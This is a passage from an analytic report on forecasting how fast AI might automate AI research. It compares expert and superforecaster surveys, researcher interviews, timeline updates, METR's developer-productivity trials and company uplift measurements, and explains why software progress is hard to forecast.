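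The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their probabilities when they assumed that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. Judging by their written explanations, one reason is that experts generally took a threefold speedup to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme changes.

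METR calls the results only suggestive. The eight experts don't represent AI researchers in general, since METR chose them for experience in technical research or in forecasting AI, and one had a doctorate in computer science. On several questions, participants' answers differed by factors of a hundred or more. Some also seem to have understood "effective compute" differently from the people who wrote the question.

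The Institute compared participants' forecasts with their accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. These questions resemble the almanac questions that Colson and Cooke rule out as seed questions, and 18 participants are too few to show whether accuracy on such questions is related to skill at judging takeoff.

In the late 2025 wave of its surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its much larger panel about AI speeding up AI development, but most of the published results concern indirect signs. The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, and the world's largest data centres to have 2.6 times their 2024 capacity by then. The median expert also expected beginners' share of new jobs at big technology companies to stay near 7% until 2040. All three forecasts describe fairly steady change. They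 don't rule out a fast takeoff, because a company could automate its research without this being clear from its share price or its hiring of beginners.

### Interviews with researchers

Interviews can show the reasoning behind numbers like these. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Eleven of the interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

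The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops still more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. AI systems would do the research in both Ana's and Ben's forecasts, but only Ana's fits this definition, because in hers each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Seventeen interviewees described a similar path to automated research. AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Their predictions diverged after that point. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data.

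Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. If that is right, AI could write nearly all of a company's code and the pace of progress could still depend on the company's best human researchers.

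Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said that people inside the labs had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Interviewees also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the labs, and that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. Most of these pressures would produce the same divide whichever side was right, so a researcher's employer is a poor guide to whose forecast to trust.

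*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a similar split over how to interpret the same visible evidence. Leading companies use AI throughout their research. Some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools programmers have always used.

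The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, ten of them through personal contacts or other interviewees' suggestions. Field alone worked out the categories for sorting the answers. The interviewees also gave no probabilities that anyone could score later.

Some did name evidence that would change their minds, and that evidence could be turned into forecasts. One company researcher suggested watching for AI that can complete 40-hour tasks, which might take "another five doublings" in task length from the level of autumn 2025. If task length doubles every seven months, five doublings would take 35 months, until mid-2028. If it doubles every four months, they would take 20 months, until spring 2027.

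Outsiders may not be able to see the most important evidence. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, mainly because selling them would help competitors and use up computing power. Forecasters outside these companies would then have few results to learn from, and nobody could score their forecasts promptly.

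### Surveys of researchers and company staff

In its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, AI Impacts asked a much larger group about an intelligence explosion. Supposing that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answers were a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point, and a 20% chance of explosive improvement in the world's technology over the same period. The middle half of the answers about explosive improvement ranged from 5% to 50%.

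These questions cover only the period after AI can do every job. AI might automate AI research years earlier, and much of the acceleration could happen in between. A researcher who expected that might give a low answer because the explosion would already be over.

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey several times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* presents the 2024 round. It came out in September 2026, when the answers were about two years old, so they predated the faster progress of 2025 and 2026.

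Staff at AI companies have more recent information about AI research, though they have a stake in it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that more than half of the company's staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. If AI did 80% of a job instantly and a person took as long as before over the rest, the job would go five times as fast. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on the remaining 20%.

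In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. The signatories were self-selected, and their statement can't be scored for accuracy because it gives no dates or probabilities. Still, many of the people closest to the work evidently think a dangerous acceleration is a real possibility.

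### When will AI take over AI research?

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in a year. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The group said this was largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that milestone.

The forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than the team had expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

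Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year, after being impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. No measurement shows which task length is right, so even a forecast based on a measured trend depends on this kind of judgement.

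The largest change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused most of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

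Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their own model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. This is one of the few forecasts of acceleration that anyone has been able to check, and it did badly. The error may be smaller than it looks, because METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, the model might have been about right.

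In December 2025 the team lengthened its timelines, largely because it expected AI to give less help before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, it shortened them because AI seemed to be giving more help than the model had predicted. The AI-driven speedup was by then five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although overall progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had been slower than predicted.

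Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several simple methods. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress gave a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff members' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company, so if that evidence is misleading, most of them will be wrong.

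Others who accepted the same evidence drew weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a comparatively gradual takeoff, now expected very rapid progress very soon.

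The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower progress a few months before METR's report. Its median forecast for AGI, as defined at the start, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The older AI Impacts survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is useful for comparison because it covered 2,778 researchers in 2023.

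| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
| The same panel | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
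| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI coding | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| The same team | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
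| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | All occupations are fully automatable | 2116 |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2116, but they are for several different milestones. Comparing the same people's forecasts for different milestones can show how much the choice of milestone affects the date, since each person presumably holds one view of AI.

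The median expert on the Institute's panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050, so the choice of milestone changes the date by 20 years. It makes much less difference in the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give roughly even odds that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist by the end of that year.

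This difference is partly a disagreement about takeoff speed. If AI takes over AI research and soon builds AI that can do everything else, all the advanced milestones arrive close together, and it hardly matters which one a forecaster chooses. If progress stays slow, the milestones may be decades apart. Suppose AI systems take over AI research in 2035, as Ana and Ben expect, and AGI requires uplift to double ten more times. Ana would then expect AGI in about 2038 and Ben in about 2061, a 23-year gap due only to their disagreement about takeoff speed.

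Forecasters disagree even about similar milestones. The panel's AGI and the AI that Lifland and colleagues expect to beat top experts are close enough to compare. The panel sets a lower bar for ability, a 90th-percentile professional rather than a top expert, but it also requires that the system be on sale at a limited cost and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. Lifland and colleagues give their milestone a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, whereas the panel's median expert gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039. The price and agreement requirements might add a few years, but hardly enough to explain the difference between these forecasts.

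New evidence explains some of the gap, since the panel answered about six months before METR's report. But the two groups were already far apart in April, when Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2028. Most of the gap seems to come from a real disagreement about how AI will develop.

Conditions attached to a forecast can also shift its date. The panel's date of 2050 applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI is 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. If governments imposed a pause in early 2027, those forecasts would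 be neither right nor wrong.

Predictions by company leaders are harder to place in the table. Describing the panel's first results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. "Human-level" could mean anything from passing university examinations to replacing every office worker, so part of the gap between the leaders' and the panel's forecasts may come from different definitions.

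### How wording changes the answers

Even when the milestone is the same, the form of the question can change the forecast date. A forecaster can name the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening (the fixed-probability form) or give the chance that it will happen by a certain year (the fixed-year form). AI Impacts has found that researchers' answers to the two forms don't match, though anyone with a settled view should answer them consistently.

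The 2016 question about a top-forty hit shows the size of the effect. The fixed-probability form gave a wait of ten years for a 50% chance. The 27.5% chance from the fixed-year form implies a wait of about 22 years, more than twice as long, if the chance is the same every year.

METR's pilot used the fixed-year form, asking about a tripling before 2029, while most of the timelines in the table are fixed-probability dates. If the same effect applies to takeoff, asking the pilot's participants for a year would have made them seem to expect acceleration sooner.

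Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the medians for every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, with a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. In the 2022 survey, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, a gap of 104 years. In one year, the occupations median moved 48 years earlier, while the tasks median moved 13. The occupations median shifted so much that it probably does not reflect a firm belief about the early twenty-second century.

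When people think about occupations, they may picture the hardest jobs to automate, or whole people with responsibilities and colleagues, while "every task" sounds like a list of separate problems. Wording could affect forecasts about AI research in the same way, since it is both an occupation and a set of tasks. In METR's pilot, the experts' forecasts stayed near 20% when they assumed that AI could beat researchers at month-long projects, but rose above 50% when they assumed a panel had agreed that AI could replace researchers. The experts may have had good reasons for treating these as different achievements, but a forecaster who reads only "AI has automated research" could have either in mind.

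The Institute's question about "rapid" progress had a different problem. Judges can't check whether progress has been rapid the way they can check a test score, so the Institute asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. The average answer, 23%, is therefore a predicted share of the panel, although the Institute first reported it as the probability of rapid progress.

Consider a panellist who gives rapid progress a 40% chance. This panellist expects that if it happens, half the panel will choose "rapid" and the others will choose "moderate", because people disagree about such descriptions. If it doesn't happen, 5% will choose "rapid" anyway. The correct answer to the Institute's question is then

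0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

A panellist can therefore answer 23% while believing that rapid progress is nearly twice as likely as that.

After readers pointed out the error, the Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the panel. A commenter there quoted the corrected wording, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. The original version had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger wrote in a December 2025 article that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

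In spring 2026 the Institute worded its AGI question more carefully, asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. That either happens or doesn't, so the answers really are probabilities, but they are still partly forecasts of other people's opinions. A panellist who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2040, but expects the rest of the panel to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045.

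## How well do people judge how much AI speeds up their own work?

Many takeoff forecasts start from an estimate of how much AI speeds up work today, so an error in that estimate carries over into the forecast. The AI Futures Project, for example, now gives the most weight to a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The method assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

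In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 when AI becomes an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The same calculation gives 13 months if the current uplift is 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2.

Researchers can already check estimates of present uplift by timing people with and without AI.

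### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the participants $150 an hour.

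Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

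METR also asked outside experts to predict the result, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

| Estimate | Time taken with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% less | 1.64 |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less | 1.61 |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less | 1.32 |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

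AI slowed the developers down, but after months of using it they still believed it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few participants. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone predicted.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their own code very well, and worked on large, complicated projects. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years on a project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

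The slowdown finding is out of date because the trial used much older models. The trial also didn't cover new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI was more useful even then. At the time, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. To judge how much AI sped up a task, though, a developer has to compare the time it took with the time it would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. Each developer did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks all differed, so a 20% difference in either direction would have been hard to notice.

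Software developers have a long record of underestimating how much effort and time their projects will take. A 2003 review of surveys by Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen found that 60% to 80% of software projects ran over their planned effort or schedule, with an average effort overrun of about 30% to 40%. Jørgensen's later work found that the ranges developers gave for their estimates were also much too narrow, like those of most experts on Cooke's panels.

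But ordinary overruns can't explain METR's result. Suppose a developer expects a job to take 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, but it would take a third longer than expected either way. The true times are 80 and 60 minutes, so the uplift is still 1.33, as the developer expected. People misjudge uplift only when they misjudge the two times by different proportions. Some of METR's developers said working with AI took less effort, and an hour of easy work may feel shorter than an hour of hard work.

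### The second trial

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

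METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

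Suppose a developer has ten jobs, each of which would take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, cutting the total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those last four jobs out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

Timing the work also became harder, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

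*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data, starting from a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, and finds speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. One attempt to account for the missing tasks and developers gave 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favored high speedups. These estimates are all far below the speedups some developers reported for themselves. But the developers who benefit most from AI may also be the ones who refuse to work without it for an experiment.

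Measuring how much AI helps people gets harder as they rely on it more. METR is considering having each participant use AI either for every task or for none. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. In mid-2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless kind of virus. They had all the materials they needed but very little instruction. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs).

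Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of participants would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
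| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, with the biosecurity experts in between. That ranking holds for the success rates, but the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on the ratio of the success rate with LLMs to the rate without them. This ratio is the nearest thing here to uplift. The virologists' medians imply that LLMs would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that LLMs would double it. The virologists seem to have greatly overestimated novices but had a more modest view of what LLMs would add. The differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant.

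The trial can't show how much LLMs helped either. The percentages correspond to about five successes among 76 people without LLMs and four among 77 with them. With so few successes, the trial might have missed the effect even if LLMs had doubled the novices' chances. The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, though, since it would have meant about 21 successes in the LLM group.

Forecasts of AI's practical help were too high in these two trials, although most forecasts of its test scores have been too low. A forecaster who had raised their expectations of AI because of the test scores would have made worse predictions in both trials. A good record of predicting test scores is therefore doubtful evidence that someone can judge how much AI helps in practice.

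After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of the LLM group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because LLMs have improved a lot since mid-2025.

### What AI companies measure

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in late 2025, Anthropic reported that heavy users among its staff estimated their uplift from AI at a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. In an internal survey in April 2026, the geometric mean was 4x. These employees have better tools than METR's developers had, and much more practice using them. But they also have reason to think well of their employer's product, and they are no better able than METR's developers were to tell how long their work would have taken without it.

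Even if staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the trend in their estimates can mislead a forecaster. Over seven months, Anthropic staff's estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. METR's developers also believed their uplift was 1.25, when it was actually 0.84. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion throughout, true uplift rose from 0.84 to about 2.7. The part above 1 would have started out negative, so a forecaster could not calculate its doubling time.

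Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that AI leads, meaning that AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose from less than 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

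OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) uses records of what the company's agents do to estimate how often they complete, without human help, the tasks researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

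OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. In OpenAI's figures for August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. At those rates, a researcher who makes a quarter of their requests for the first kind of work and the rest for the second would see an overall success rate of 38.5%. Switching to an even split would raise it to 52%.

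Deciding what counts as success also takes judgement. OpenAI's earlier report of the same name, from September, used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Agents were also running for much longer, averaging 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI. That figure includes time when an agent runs without making progress, so it doesn't measure how much more each researcher got done.

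OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents, which may be easier to answer than how much faster the agents make them. The median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so the agents multiply output by about 1.7. But if losing 40% of the people would reduce output by only 20%, perhaps because large teams duplicate work, the agents multiply output by only 1.25. The respondents were choosing between hypothetical teams, and nobody has tested whether they were right.

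### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even a perfect estimate of how much AI speeds up programming would not show how much it speeds up AI research. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, a job that took 100 hours takes 50 + 5 = 55. The whole job goes about 1.8 times faster. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

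where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

In the 55-hour job, the unchanged half now takes 91% of the time, so any large further speedup would have to come from that half. For the same reason, if the 26% of Anthropic's research that AI led in August had taken no time, and AI had given no help with the rest, the research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast.

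Employees could be right that AI has made them four times faster at coding even if their company's progress is only about a fifth faster. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time programming and AI makes that part four times faster. They then get through their work 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4) = 1.43 times as fast. Suppose also that algorithms improve faster by the same factor, and that better algorithms account for half of the growth rate of effective compute. The other half comes from buying more computing power, which doesn't depend on how fast researchers work. Effective compute then grows 0.5 × 1.43 + 0.5 = 1.21 times as fast.

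OpenAI similarly wrote in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time and experiments need computing power. Its researchers were each running a record number of experiments in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so it's unclear how much of the increase was due to agents.

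The same limit applies in other sciences. Faster reading and writing will do little to speed up the work of a biologist who has to wait weeks for cells to grow. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. In their survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster.

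Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When programming takes little time, a researcher can try ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing one. But the extra work may be worth less than what people did before. Some developers in METR's second trial said they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, so the hours they saved on those tasks may not reflect the value they gained.

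### Measuring the pace directly

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoided some of these problems by looking at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

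According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of an index that combines models' scores on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

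METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.72, which matches the figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.32. The tests consist of well-defined tasks, and models may be improving more slowly at other work.

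Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though its public wording suggested otherwise. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

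Google was more cautious at first. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of it. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power Google uses to develop new Gemini models.

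Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting the company's models, or things may have changed in a few weeks. The two statements can also both be true. If research had become harder and progress would otherwise have slowed to 80% of its old pace, AI that made research 1.25 times as productive would have brought progress back to its old pace (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Google would have seen no acceleration even though AI was contributing a fifth of its progress. If research at Anthropic has also been getting harder, METR's comparison with the company's past pace could underestimate how much AI helps for the same reason.

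## How does software progress differ from the fields where these methods were validated?

Researchers long disagreed about how far to trust experts, partly because they studied different kinds of expert. Decision researchers looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists mainly at fields like physics, where the subject matter stays the same. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) concluded that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Experts tend to do well when they judge things rather than behaviour, when similar problems recur, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they find out whether they were right.

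Kahneman and Klein, who had disagreed for years about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that good intuition requires an environment regular enough to predict and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but long-range political forecasting doesn't. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. For example, a good poker player loses many hands but wins money over time.

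These conditions apply to quick judgements. An expert on a panel has time to reason and look things up, but reasoning also needs regularities to work from. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), a study of weather forecasters, found that accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. If the same is true of AI, the accuracy of a takeoff forecast may depend more on how predictable takeoff is than on which expert makes the forecast.

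### Volcanoes, food and energy beside AI

The classical model has a long record in volcanology and food safety, and forecasts of energy costs are the closest test of technology forecasting. AI software compares with these fields roughly as follows.

| | Volcanoes | Food safety | Energy costs | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Same physics, though volcanoes differ | Microbes and diets change slowly | Policy and markets can change the trend | Methods change within a few years, and AI may take over the research |
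| Units | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Disputed |
| Feedback | Frequent on small events, rare on large eruptions | Regular, from samples and case counts | Yearly | Fast on test scores, none yet on takeoff |
| Data | Mostly public | Mostly public | Mostly public | Mostly inside companies |
| Incentives | Blame for a missed eruption or a needless evacuation | Pressure from producers and regulators | Fear of ridicule | Large financial stakes |

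The physics of eruptions has not changed since 1995, but AI research has changed a great deal in two years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Anyone who learned before 2025 how fast a research team can move learned it when people wrote nearly all the code.

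AI researchers get much faster feedback than volcanologists do, but only on ordinary progress. Large eruptions are rare, and a volcanologist may never see one at the volcano in question, but can study the records of eruptions elsewhere. AI researchers have no similar record of AI taking over AI research, because no industry has yet handed its research over to its own product.

Access to data is a more practical problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list what a forecaster of takeoff would need to know, including how fast algorithms improve inside AI companies and how the companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. They found no data on this division of spending, and estimates of how much computing power went into training each model have been uncertain since 2024. A food safety panel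 can ask a public agency for its records, but Sarma and colleagues expect AI companies to hesitate to share such figures because the information could help competitors or attract regulators.

The people who can see this data also have a stake in what others conclude from it. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies would have to follow any rules that governments adopt in response. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, but independent forecasters have much less information. Volcanologists rarely have to choose between independence and information, because the people who run the instruments have no commercial stake in the volcano.

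Unstable methods, private data and financial stakes all make it harder to elicit expert judgments about software progress. Experts in this field are also less able than volcanologists to agree on what they are measuring.

### How do researchers measure software progress?

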